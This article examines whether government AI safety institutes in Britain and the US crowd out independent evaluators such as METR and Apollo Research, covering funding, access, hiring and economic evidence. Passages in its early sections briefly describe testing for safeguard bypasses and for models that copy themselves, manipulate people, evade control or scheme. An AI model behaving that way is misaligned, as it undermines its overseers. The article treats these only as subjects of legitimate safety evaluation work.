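# Crowding out of independent AI evaluators by government safety institutes

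## State institutes and independent evaluators

Several governments run institutes that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their public release. The most relevant here are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), neither of which charges the companies whose models it tests. Nonprofits and private firms do similar work, and the best known are METR and Apollo Research. The government institutes and these independent evaluators recruit from the same pool of researchers and rely on the same few companies for access to unreleased models.

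Economists call it crowding out when a government service causes private provision to shrink, and crowding in when it causes private provision to grow. Free state testing could plausibly do either to private evaluators. Which one happens matters a good deal, because state institutes and private evaluators supply most of what outsiders know about a new model's dangers before its release.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for private audits of these companies, sets the cutoff at models no more than a year behind the state of the art. State institutes, such as AISI and CAISI, are government bodies that test these models. Independent evaluators are nonprofits or companies that test the models or review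 their safety and belong to neither a government nor a developer.

### What an evaluation involves

A frontier model evaluation tries to find out what a model can do, or tends to do, by giving it tasks and scoring the results. The simplest example of a dangerous-capability test is a hacking task. The tester sets up a computer system with a known weakness, hides a string of characters behind it, gives the model a command line, and checks whether the model returns the string. Scoring takes no judgement because the model either finds the string or doesn't. With enough tasks, sorted by how much experience a human would need to solve them, the tester can track the success rate from one model to the next.

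The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in this and other areas for two years before publishing its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the technology news site DIGIT. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, which requires up to ten years of human experience. The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. These figures were soon out of date. In 2026 AISI examined Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had deemed too dangerous to release, and warned that it could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis.

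A model that could help someone build a weapon may still refuse to do so. Evaluators therefore also test safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to keep dangerous answers from users, by looking for wordings or tricks that get past them. Other tests examine what a model does when it works alone. The AI Security Institute, for instance, tests whether models can carry out their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people or otherwise evade attempts to control them.

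All this is narrower than an audit of the company. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to check a developer's information security, its internal use of its own models and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the models it sells. They grade such checks on four levels of assurance. By their grading, even the best outside work at the start of 2026 reached only the lowest level, whether a government or a nonprofit did it. The second level would require more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and the top two are not yet feasible.

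### From invitation to published result

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders test a model before its public release. They need the developer to give them access, because only the developer has the model. State institutes tend to have standing agreements that cover successive models. More generally, Brundage and colleagues describe how developers usually share non-public information with outside assessors through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

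The agreement determines what the developer lets the evaluator use. At a minimum, this includes the model itself and a quota of tokens, the fragments of text in which developers meter usage. Fuller access can include more time, internal documents, the company's own systems and conversations with its staff. Each of these limits affects the result. A team with a few days and a small quota can show that a model did something dangerous, but it has much weaker grounds for concluding that the model is incapable of doing so.

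The testers then run their tasks and attacks and tell the developer what they found, leaving it time to fix the problems. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. According to CEPA, OpenAI had fixed all of them by the release.

Results reach the public by two main routes. The evaluator can publish its own report, as AISI did within a week for Mythos, or the developer can describe the findings in the system card (also called a model card) that it publishes with a new model. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis from the AI policy news site Transformer, compared the two state institutes' contributions to recent cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This may mean that CAISI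 found less, but developers choose what to include in their cards. CAISI may have made findings that were never published, which is more likely because in June the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its own model assessments.

Findings can also stay private. Standards for how developers should deal with outside assessors are still new, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. A state institute without legal powers is in much the same position here as a small nonprofit, because both need the developer's permission to see that information.

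### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute came out of the AI safety summit held at Bletchley Park in 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's research remained broader than that list, and in mid-2026 it still covered the alignment of AI systems (how reliably they behave as people intend) and the control of misaligned ones, as well as cyber misuse, safeguards and the influence of AI on people's opinions.

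AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that serves the prime minister and cabinet, as set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute already had close ties to the centre of government, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. She then became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

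AISI cannot impose decisions on companies or other parts of government, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily. According to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), it had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CEPA names OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that share models with it before release. Any further influence it has comes through the rest of the state, and Transformer describes it as feeding into regulation and working with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Because AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, it has reason to be careful when politicians discuss binding rules. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading "a delicate path" in October as calls for regulation grew louder.

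The institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, which is roughly consistent with the government's June 2025 spending review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put AISI's share at £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, and Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share covers the same period, it averages £60 million a year.

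In October 2026, HM Treasury promised "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget four days later included the sum, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026*. The Treasury's entry for the money gives a total but doesn't say how many years it covers. Over the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual budget to around £100 million. If it were all for a single year, it would nearly treble the budget. Comparing the whole £120 million with one year of another organisation's spending can therefore mislead.

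Nor does all of AISI's money pay for testing. The institute has more than £15 million in grants to give to outside researchers, does its own research on remedies, and maintains Inspect, an open-source software platform for running evaluations that anyone can use. Part of the new money will go on developing technical standards. (The institute also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion, which does not show up in the £66 million.)

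The usual staff figure is "over a hundred" technical people, which is a minimum. DSIT used it in its annual report in July, and the AI minister used it again in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The figure excludes policy, operations and strategy teams.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute has a more awkward place in government. An executive order under President Biden established it in 2023, also as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration later gave it its present name, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The renamed institute kept testing AI, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety towards speeding AI up. Among other things, it published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

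CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It first signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to match the administration's AI plan. The agreements provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards, and joint research.

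Frontier developers have no legal duty to listen to CAISI. As of July 2026, no statute set out its tasks, which include running the voluntary agreements, evaluating foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which does have power over developers. In 2026 the department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, though by Transformer's account CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision. Developers may well consider the department's powers when deciding whether to cooperate with CAISI, so cooperation is probably a little less voluntary in the US than in the UK.

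CAISI has a modest budget, which Transformer put at about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the other $5 million comes from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre is spreading over two years. One bill before Congress that summer would have raised CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that a procedural ceiling in the House allowed. A draft bill that had not been introduced would have authorised $100 million.

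By the same estimate, AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If the staff ratio is based on AISI's hundred or so technical staff, CAISI would have about thirty people. Transformer does not specify which AISI headcount it used, and including AISI's policy and operations teams would give a higher figure. CAISI's staff are strong, and include its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

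If state testing draws people, money or developers' attention away from independent evaluators through sheer size, the effect should appear first around the larger British institute. Because CAISI is so small, a finding that it had displaced nobody would be only weak evidence against crowding out.

### The independent evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and its main concern is whether developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history, METR has measured what agents can do, from suggesting small code edits to conducting fully autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. METR was also an early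 supporter of the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models' measured capabilities increase, and many developers have since adopted similar policies.

METR, the best-known independent evaluator, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens from them. It also has close ties to governments. AISI is both a funder and a research partner of METR, and competes with it as a tester. METR also belongs to a consortium that NIST set up around the American institute, and it earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office.

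Apollo Research is headquartered in London, as is AISI. It focuses on deception and scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. CEPA, which calls Apollo a start-up, says one reason such specialists exist is that different risks require different expertise and AISI does not cover the full range.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that covers biology, helped build a widely used test of practical virology, with questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Developers have used such tests to judge how much a model could help someone without that training. Among commercial evaluators, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) tests how well models can attack computer systems, and Gray Swan specialises in breaking safeguards, partly through public contests that pay people for successful attacks. Both have worked for frontier developers and, unlike METR, are often hired by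 the company whose model they are testing.

The field has a fringe of organisations that might become auditors if the demand appeared. Among the co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* are people from METR and Apollo, from the research group Transluce, and from UL Solutions, a long-established company that tests and certifies the safety of ordinary products. None gives AISI or CAISI as an affiliation. The paper calls for many more private auditors, and some of its authors work for organisations that would stand to gain from this, which is worth knowing when one reads it. (The authors note that their names on it do not commit their employers.)

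### Two opposing claims

One claim is that state institutes draw staff, testing opportunities and donations away from independent evaluators. Few people can do this work well, and METR and Apollo cannot hire a researcher who joins AISI. State institutes also have resources that no nonprofit can match, including national security information that the developers themselves lack. A developer that already gets free testing from a state institute has less reason to use its limited time before a release on another evaluator, and donors may decide that government funding is enough.

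The opposing claim is that the institutes legitimise independent evaluation and help it grow. Before 2023, examining an unreleased model was an unusual favour to ask of a developer. The largest developers have now signed agreements to let governments do it, and a company that gives one outsider access finds it harder to justify refusing others. The institutes can also give independent evaluators money and free software, as AISI does. The more a government cares about testing, the more outside testing it may want, if only because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, nobody should rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility.

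## What crowding out would mean and how to detect it

The two claims differ about cause and effect, so the present size of METR or Apollo Research cannot show which is right. Choosing between the claims requires knowing how much independent evaluation there would have been if governments had tested less, which nobody can observe directly.

Crowding out occurs when state evaluation causes there to be less independent evaluation than there would have been without it, and crowding in occurs when it causes there to be more. An evaluator can therefore grow every year and still be affected by crowding out, if it would have grown faster without state evaluation. A shrinking evaluator may still exist only because of government help.

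Neither term implies a judgement. In *Heart of Darkness*, a theoretical paper on government and company research, David and Hall (2000) ask whether crowding out is necessarily bad. People who worry about it usually assume that the private sector does too little research to begin with. If companies are instead racing each other in the same line of research, society may lose little when some give up, although David and Hall found little evidence on how common this is. Similarly, it would matter less if METR dropped a test that AISI also runs than if it dropped one that nobody else runs.

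### What it is easily mistaken for

State institutes and independent evaluators compete for people and for time with unreleased models. If a METR researcher takes a job at AISI, whether independent evaluation shrinks depends on how quickly and how well METR fills the post. METR may hire someone equally good from a university within a month, or the post may stay empty for a year.

A falling independent share is also weak evidence of crowding out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent evaluators grow from 50 people to 80 while state institutes grow from 10 to 120. The independent share falls from 83% to 40% even though there are 30 more independent evaluators than before. The share would be the same whether independent evaluators would have reached 100 without the institutes, which is crowding out, or only 70, which is crowding in.

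An evaluator can also decline for reasons unrelated to the government. A large donor's investments may fall, a developer may hire the evaluator's best people, or new models may become too capable for its tests. If any of these happened in the year that a government doubled its institute's budget, the timing would wrongly suggest that the budget increase caused the decline.

### The crowd-out coefficient

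The crowd-out coefficient is the change in independent evaluation that one added unit of state evaluation causes. Let S₀ and S₁ be a smaller and a larger amount of state evaluation, and let I₀ and I₁ be the amounts of independent evaluation that would exist alongside each, with everything else the same. The coefficient is then

c = (I₁ − I₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

A coefficient c of −1 means full crowding out, zero means no effect, and a positive number means crowding in. The total amount of evaluation changes by (1 + c) for each unit that the state adds, so at −1 a government that expands its institute adds nothing to the total. Only one of I₀ and I₁ ever happens, so a researcher has to estimate the other.

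In a hypothetical example, a state institute hires 60 researchers, of whom 20 come from independent evaluators, 25 from developers and universities, and 15 are new to the field. The independent evaluators replace 12 of the 20, so they are 8 short. The coefficient is −8/60, or about −0.13. If none of the other 40 recruits was already working as an outside evaluator, the number of evaluators outside the developers rises by 52.

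A third of the institute's recruits came from independent evaluators, but a coefficient of −0.33 would overstate the loss because the evaluators replaced some of them. The −0.13 figure may understate it, because it assumes that none of the other 40 recruits would have joined an independent evaluator. If 10 of them would have, the shortfall is 18 people and the coefficient is −0.30. Departure records would miss those 10 people, because they never resigned from an independent evaluator.

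Now suppose the institute also gives grants that pay for 14 posts at independent evaluators. Starting again from the shortfall of 8, the evaluators end up 6 ahead, and the coefficient becomes +0.10. The institute has still poached 20 people, so an independent evaluator could correctly complain about losing staff to the state even while the state was, on balance, helping the field grow.

The coefficient can also fall below −1. If an institute hires the two founders of an eight-person nonprofit and the other six employees then leave to work for AI developers, the independent sector loses eight evaluators while the state gains only two. This is unlikely in a large industry but quite possible in a field with many small teams.

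The answer also depends on whether one counts researchers or spending. David and Hall show that when the number of researchers is fixed, each one the government hires leaves one fewer in the private sector, yet private research spending can rise because all researchers' pay goes up. Headcount is therefore a safer measure than spending, at least in the short run. It is still crude, because it misses the loss of expertise when a team replaces its most experienced virologist with a recent graduate.

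### Where it would show up

Displacement could happen through researchers, payments from developers, donations or access, and each would leave different traces.

If the institutes are drawing researchers away, independent evaluators should lose staff to them, take longer to fill posts after an institute's recruitment rounds, and have to raise pay. The effect should be stronger at Apollo, which is in the same city as AISI, than at METR in Berkeley. With crowding in, people trained at an institute would leave to join independent evaluators or start new ones.

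Commercial firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan could lose payments from developers, but METR could not, because it takes no money from AI companies. If state institutes are crowding out paid evaluators, developers would probably drop or shrink paid contracts after signing an agreement with an institute, especially in the areas it tests for free. If contracts shrink just as much for firms that test something the institute doesn't, something other than the institute is probably the cause.

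If government funding were crowding out donations, donors would give less than they had planned after a government announced more money, as the Treasury did for AISI in October 2026. Giving can fall for many other reasons, so it would help to ask donors why they turned a grant down.

Access is harder to observe from outside. A developer with two weeks between finishing a model and releasing it might give a state institute ten days and an independent evaluator the remaining four, or none. Evidence of crowding out would be shorter testing periods and smaller quotas for independent evaluators on models that institutes had tested, and system cards that mentioned no outside evaluator except an institute. If state testing instead leads to wider access, developers that sign agreements with a government should start admitting other outside evaluators soon afterwards.

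These effects can work in opposite directions, and they also overlap. If an evaluator loses a donation and cuts two jobs as a result, adding the lost money to the lost jobs would count the same damage twice.

### Why growth on both sides proves little

Even if state institutes and independent evaluators are both growing, the institutes could be crowding out the evaluators, because rising alarm about AI can enlarge both at once.

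In another invented case, independent evaluators employ 100 people. The public grows more worried about AI, and without any state institute, donors and developers would have paid for 200. A government responds to the same worry by hiring 100 evaluators of its own, and the independent evaluators grow to only 170 people. A graph would show both groups growing quickly, but the coefficient is −0.3, because the 100 state hires left the independent sector with 30 fewer people than it would otherwise have had.

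Economists who study research and development (R&D) have struggled with this problem for decades. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) review 35 years of statistical work on whether government research money displaces companies' own. They point out that a discovery such as gene-splicing makes a whole area more promising, so governments and companies may both put money into it. A simple comparison across industries would then suggest that the public money had attracted the private money.

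A 1984 study by Lichtenberg, which they describe, gives an idea of how much this can matter. Comparing companies with one another, Lichtenberg found that those with more government research contracts mostly spent more of their own money on research too. But when Lichtenberg looked at changes within each company, the relationship turned negative. The companies that won contracts had been heavy spenders on research all along. (David and colleagues add that errors in the data can push this kind of estimate downwards, so the second result isn't beyond doubt either.)

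Something similar may have happened in AI in the autumn of 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on private bodies that would assess AI systems, reports that in September Anthropic and OpenAI responded to mounting public and political pressure by promising to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. In October, the Treasury promised AISI its additional £120 million. If the same pressure led to both decisions, their timing is not evidence that state testing helped the independent evaluators or left them unharmed.

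Comparing an evaluator's size before and after a government contract can also miss crowding in that happens before the award. Lichtenberg noticed that companies do a good deal of research to qualify for government contracts, so their own spending can rise before they win any. An independent evaluator might likewise hire biologists in the hope of a contract from AISI.

David and Hall's remedy is to look for shocks, which are policy changes on one side that let a researcher see how the other responds. The best shock would change the amount of state testing for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI seemed. The procedural ceiling that limited CAISI's proposed budget to $20 million in 2026 comes close, because it had little to do with how much testing the country needed. But a rise of about $5 million is probably too small to have a detectable effect on other organisations.

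### What economists have found about research spending

David and colleagues collected 33 sets of results. In 11 of them, public money had on balance replaced private money, and in most of the others it had added to private spending. They did not consider this conclusive, partly because the studies covered such different countries, industries and kinds of funding that they doubted a single right answer existed.

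Displacement appeared in 9 of 19 results for companies or parts of companies, but in only 2 of 14 for whole industries or countries. One possible reason is that research by one company helps others, which a study of single companies would miss. But the common-cause problem is also worse at the industry level, and government demand raises researchers' pay, which can increase private spending even when no more research takes place. David and colleagues leave open how much of the difference each of these explains.

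The results also depend on which companies are studied. Blank and Stigler, whose 1957 study began this literature, used data on 1,564 American manufacturers. Companies with government contracts employed proportionally fewer scientists on their own research, which suggested displacement. When Blank and Stigler looked only at companies that did some research, the difference almost disappeared. Among companies with more than 5,000 employees, for which they had their best data, it reversed.

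Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between programmes. Wallsten (1999) studied an American scheme of grants for small businesses and concluded, from only 81 observations, that each dollar replaced nearly a dollar of the company's own research money. Klette and Moen studied Norwegian grants that required companies to pay half the cost of a project. The companies took their half from their normal research budgets, so at first the grants didn't change how much of their own money they spent on research, but their research later seems to have settled at a permanently higher level.

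Cutting government funding also doesn't simply reverse the effects of increasing it. For a study published in 1984, Mansfield and Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 companies about energy technologies. An extra dollar from the government led the companies to add 6 cents of their own over two years. When the government withdrew a dollar, they cut 25 cents of their own spending over the first two years and another 19 cents in the third. If AI evaluation is at all similar, evidence about AISI's growth would be a poor guide to the effects of closing it.

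Newer work is more favourable to public spending. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews roughly the last 20 years of studies, mainly on subsidies and tax credits, and concludes that public support usually increases the research that companies pay for themselves. Among the earlier surveys it summarises, one from 2014 found that about 60% of studies supported crowding in, and one from 2015 found that recent studies were more likely to do so than older ones. Fornaro considers recent studies more reliable because they tend to have fuller data and better ways of isolating cause and effect.

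The Czech study *Crowding in or crowding out?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2025), for example, used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares applicants that narrowly qualified for a subsidy with others that narrowly missed it. Because the two groups are otherwise much alike, a later difference between them probably comes from the subsidy. Among small and medium-sized firms, each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.5 units of additional research spending, according to the study's own summary.

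Results like this may be easier to publish than results that show no effect. Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, pooled 52 studies and corrected for this bias. They rejected the idea that subsidies displace private research, but they also found no evidence that subsidies attract much more of it. On their reading, the typical effect on private research is close to zero, so a subsidy increases total research by roughly the amount it funds. This estimate is probably a safer guide than the larger positive figures. Fornaro also warns that publication bias may have affected the newer review's conclusions.

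Nearly all of this concerns money that governments give to companies, whereas state institutes do most of their testing themselves. Far fewer studies cover research in governments' own laboratories, and their findings conflict. *The impact of public R&D expenditure on business R&D* (Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe, 2003) found that defence research in public laboratories and universities crowds out companies' research, while civilian public research has no effect on it. *The effects of R&D subsidies and publicly performed R&D on business R&D* (Ziesemer, 2019) surveyed a small group of studies and found that research by public bodies generally stimulates private research, though the effects of particular kinds are disputed.

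Public research has sometimes left other research unharmed or helped it. Fornaro describes a study which found that the agricultural research centres Brazil set up from the 1970s onwards produced new work on the country's soils and crops without displacing research at other institutions. Toole found that American pharmaceutical companies spent more on research six to eight years after an increase in publicly funded basic research outside the industry. The companies could build on what the public researchers had learned.

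AISI resembles both the civilian and the defence laboratories. It publishes research and gives away its Inspect software, which other evaluators can build on. But it also works on weapons and cyber-attacks, where it has good reason to keep some findings secret, and those findings do little to help other evaluators.

### How far this carries over to AI evaluation

The R&D studies give some reason to doubt that state testing displaces independent evaluation one for one. They are a poor guide to how much it does displace, because AI evaluation is a much smaller field and depends on so few companies.

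Perhaps a few hundred people outside the developers do this work, though that is a rough guess. If it is right, AISI, with more than a hundred technical staff, employs a large share of them. David and colleagues expect public research to add to private research more readily when the government employs a small share of the researchers, when the supply of researchers responds quickly to demand, and when public money goes out as grants rather than contracts. Britain probably doesn't meet the first condition. The second is doubtful anywhere in the short run, because people need time to gain experience with dangerous-capability tests. AISI's £15 million or more in grants fits the third, but most of its budget goes on other things.

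Averages are less useful here because there are so few developers. METR's pilot risk assessments involved five companies, and *Key Institutional Considerations* describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of developers. In a study of a thousand manufacturers, one firm's unusual decision has little effect on the average, but if one frontier developer decides that government testing is enough, a commercial evaluator may lose a fifth of its possible customers. The R&D literature also offers little guidance on access, because a manufacturer can decide for itself how much research to do, while an independent evaluator with plenty of staff and money still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

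Another problem is that AISI dates only from 2023, while Toole's effect took at least six years to appear. The losses from crowding out, such as a vacant post or a cancelled contract, would probably come early, and the gains, such as former AISI staff founding their own organisations, would come later. An estimate made in 2026 could therefore be accurate for the first three years but have the wrong sign for the first ten.

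No study appears to have measured crowding out among AI evaluators. The closest work is *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, in which Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare ways of creating new tests. They argue that grants to outside organisations encourage other evaluators to develop, whereas a state institute building a test itself does not. This is plausible, and it would mean that the coefficient depends on how an institute spends its money as well as how much. But they offer it as one consideration among several and do not test it with data.

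A study of the effect would have too few organisations for most of the statistical methods above. Case studies would be more practical. They could track where each institute's recruits had worked, whether their old employers replaced them, and which evaluators each developer gave access to before and after it signed an agreement with a government.

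## Competition for evaluation researchers

A government safety institute can harm independent evaluators most directly by hiring the people they need. The argument that this is happening depends on four premises: few people can test frontier models well, the number of such people grows slowly, the institutes recruit from independent evaluators, and the evaluators fail to replace those who leave. There is good evidence that the field is small but much weaker evidence that evaluators cannot replace the people they lose, and the argument proves little without that premise.

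### How small the field is

Even supporters of private auditing worry about a lack of staff. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there are too few skilled people to carry out the audits that Massachusetts legislators have proposed. The proposal would require a compliance audit every year and an evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". AI companies and safety officials told Curi (2026) much the same, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

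The known team sizes are consistent with the guess that a few hundred people outside the developers do this work. AISI has more than a hundred technical staff, and METR had 35 staff of all kinds in August 2026. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* puts CAISI's staff at just under 200, but Transformer's comparison with AISI implies about thirty. CAISI's budget of about $15 million supports the lower figure, because 200 staff would leave only $75,000 per person for salaries, computing and everything else.

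In teams this small, a single project can occupy much of the staff. In October, according to Irwin, six METR staff, about a sixth of its August team, were to receive employee-style access for one piece of work.

### How fast it can grow

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that hiring limits the organization more than funding does. In an interview with Business Insider, reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), she said that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger. It was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and still could not hire enough people.

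METR had given a more positive account of its hiring two months earlier. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for a run of good hires. The new staff included researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. METR also gave permanent jobs to some of its best contractors. The two accounts are compatible if METR has plenty of applicants but few who could lead an investigation without years of practice. The progress report is also addressed to donors, which gives METR a reason to emphasise its hiring successes.

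The backgrounds of METR's staff matter more than the number of applicants. In the online discussion of Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy v3*, Barnes wrote that only two or three of METR's employees had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before joining. Another participant objected that about half the names on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years. Barnes replied that one had come straight from an undergraduate degree, another partway through a doctorate, and that several had worked on policy or grants. Both can be right, since many of these people were interested in AI safety long before they had paid work in it. Barnes's point matters more for the supply of evaluators, because if METR can train a new graduate to be a useful researcher, it doesn't need to find an experienced evaluator each time it loses one.

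Developers' own staff are another large pool of potential recruits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people could control it, according to 金融界. Most of the signatories are presumably not evaluators, and most will stay at their companies, but they outnumber all the evaluators outside the developers several times over.

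The number of beginners can therefore grow quickly, but not the number of experienced people. Irwin reports that training may take longer than many expect. Rules meant to protect independence could further slow the hiring of experienced people. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs in either direction. An evaluator's quickest way to get someone who already knows how frontier models work is to hire from industry, and a one-year cooling-off period would delay such hires.

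### What state hiring does to pay and to other employers

The elasticity of labour supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a job rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of other employers' demand, η, is the percentage by which they cut posts when pay rises by 1%. Together, these determine how much of a state institute's hiring is offset by reduced staffing at other employers.

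Suppose that L people work in a field, nearly all of them outside the state, and that the state then hires ΔS people.

1. At the old rate of pay there are now more posts than people, so employers bid against each other and pay rises by some fraction x.
2. Higher pay brings εxL new people into the field.
3. Higher pay also leads other employers to give up ηxL posts.
4. Pay stops rising when the newcomers and the abandoned posts together cover the state's hires, so ΔS = (ε + η)xL.
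5. Other employers' loss, as a share of the state's hires, is therefore ηxL / (ε + η)xL, which simplifies to η / (η + ε).

If the elasticity of supply (ε) is 2 and the elasticity of demand (η) is 1, one third of the state's hires are offset by losses at other employers. For example, if the state hires 30 people in a field of 300, pay rises by 3.3%, other employers lose 10 people, and 20 newcomers enter the field. If supply is nearly fixed, say at ε = 0.1, the share offset rises to 91%. The same 30 hires then raise pay by 9%, and other employers lose about 27 people.

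Whether government hiring takes staff from independent evaluators depends mainly on how fast it happens. Over a few months, hardly anyone can become an experienced evaluator, so it is plausible that the institutes recruit largely from independent organizations. Over several years, graduates and software engineers can retrain, and the supply of evaluators is more likely to grow to meet demand. A burst of government hiring therefore does more damage to independent organizations than the same number of hires spread over five years.

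The formula assumes that the state is a small employer, but AISI is no longer small. If the state already employs a fraction s of the field, η(1 − s) replaces η in both places. When s is one third, the shares fall to 25% and 87%, because less of the field remains outside the state to be hired away. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about ε.

More importantly, the "other employers" include the developers, whose safety teams hire the same people. Developers can easily absorb a rise in researchers' pay, since it is small compared with what they spend on computing. A nonprofit with a fixed payroll has to cut its headcount by about 1% for each 1% rise in pay. Suppose, for illustration, that independent evaluators have a fifth of the jobs outside the state and an η of 1, while developers have the other four fifths and an η of 0.2. The evaluators then account for more than half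 of the researchers lost by employers outside the state. For each person the state hires, they lose 0.08 of a researcher if ε is 2 and 0.43 if ε is 0.1, which correspond to headcount crowd-out coefficients of −0.08 and −0.43.

Barnes says METR can raise more money when it needs to, so it is somewhat better protected than the example suggests. An evaluator with less generous donors would be closer to the example.

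In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee used the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, and found that higher federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on salaries, so part of each increase went to higher pay for the same work. Goolsbee estimated that conventional calculations, which ignore this, overstate the effectiveness of government research spending by 30 to 50%. Companies that received no federal money also had to pay the higher salaries, so public spending could displace their research.

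Goolsbee's result shows that the mechanism is real in large labour markets where training takes years. It doesn't give a value of ε for AI evaluation, where METR hires people partway through their doctorates. A physicist's salary in a defence build-up also depends on federal contracts that pay well, whereas AISI pays less than its competitors.

### What the employers pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, a 2026 listing for the team that tests models' hacking ability and autonomy, gives salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. AISI has to go outside the government's usual pay framework for digital jobs to reach even these levels. The top salary consists of £76,475 in basic pay and a £68,525 technical allowance. AISI's *Careers* page also lists a pension contribution of 28.97% of basic pay, excluding the allowance, which is worth about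 £22,000 a year at the top grade.

METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a listing from the same year, offers $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates. AISI's highest salary falls below that range unless the pound is worth over $1.72, far above its value in recent years. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a scathing blog post about METR, quotes a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyber-attacks.

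METR competes for researchers mainly with AI developers. It describes its basic salaries on its careers page as competitive with those of leading AI companies, but as a nonprofit it cannot offer shares, which can be worth a great deal. The Anthropic researcher Collin Burns gave up valuable stock when he left for a government job in 2026, according to The Next Web.

METR has raised the bottom of its pay range for research scientists by 58% and the top by 23% since an older listing, which offered $158,000 to $365,000. Competition from government institutes could have caused this increase, but so could competition from developers or METR's success in raising money. A government institute whose top salary is below METR's minimum is unlikely to be the main cause.

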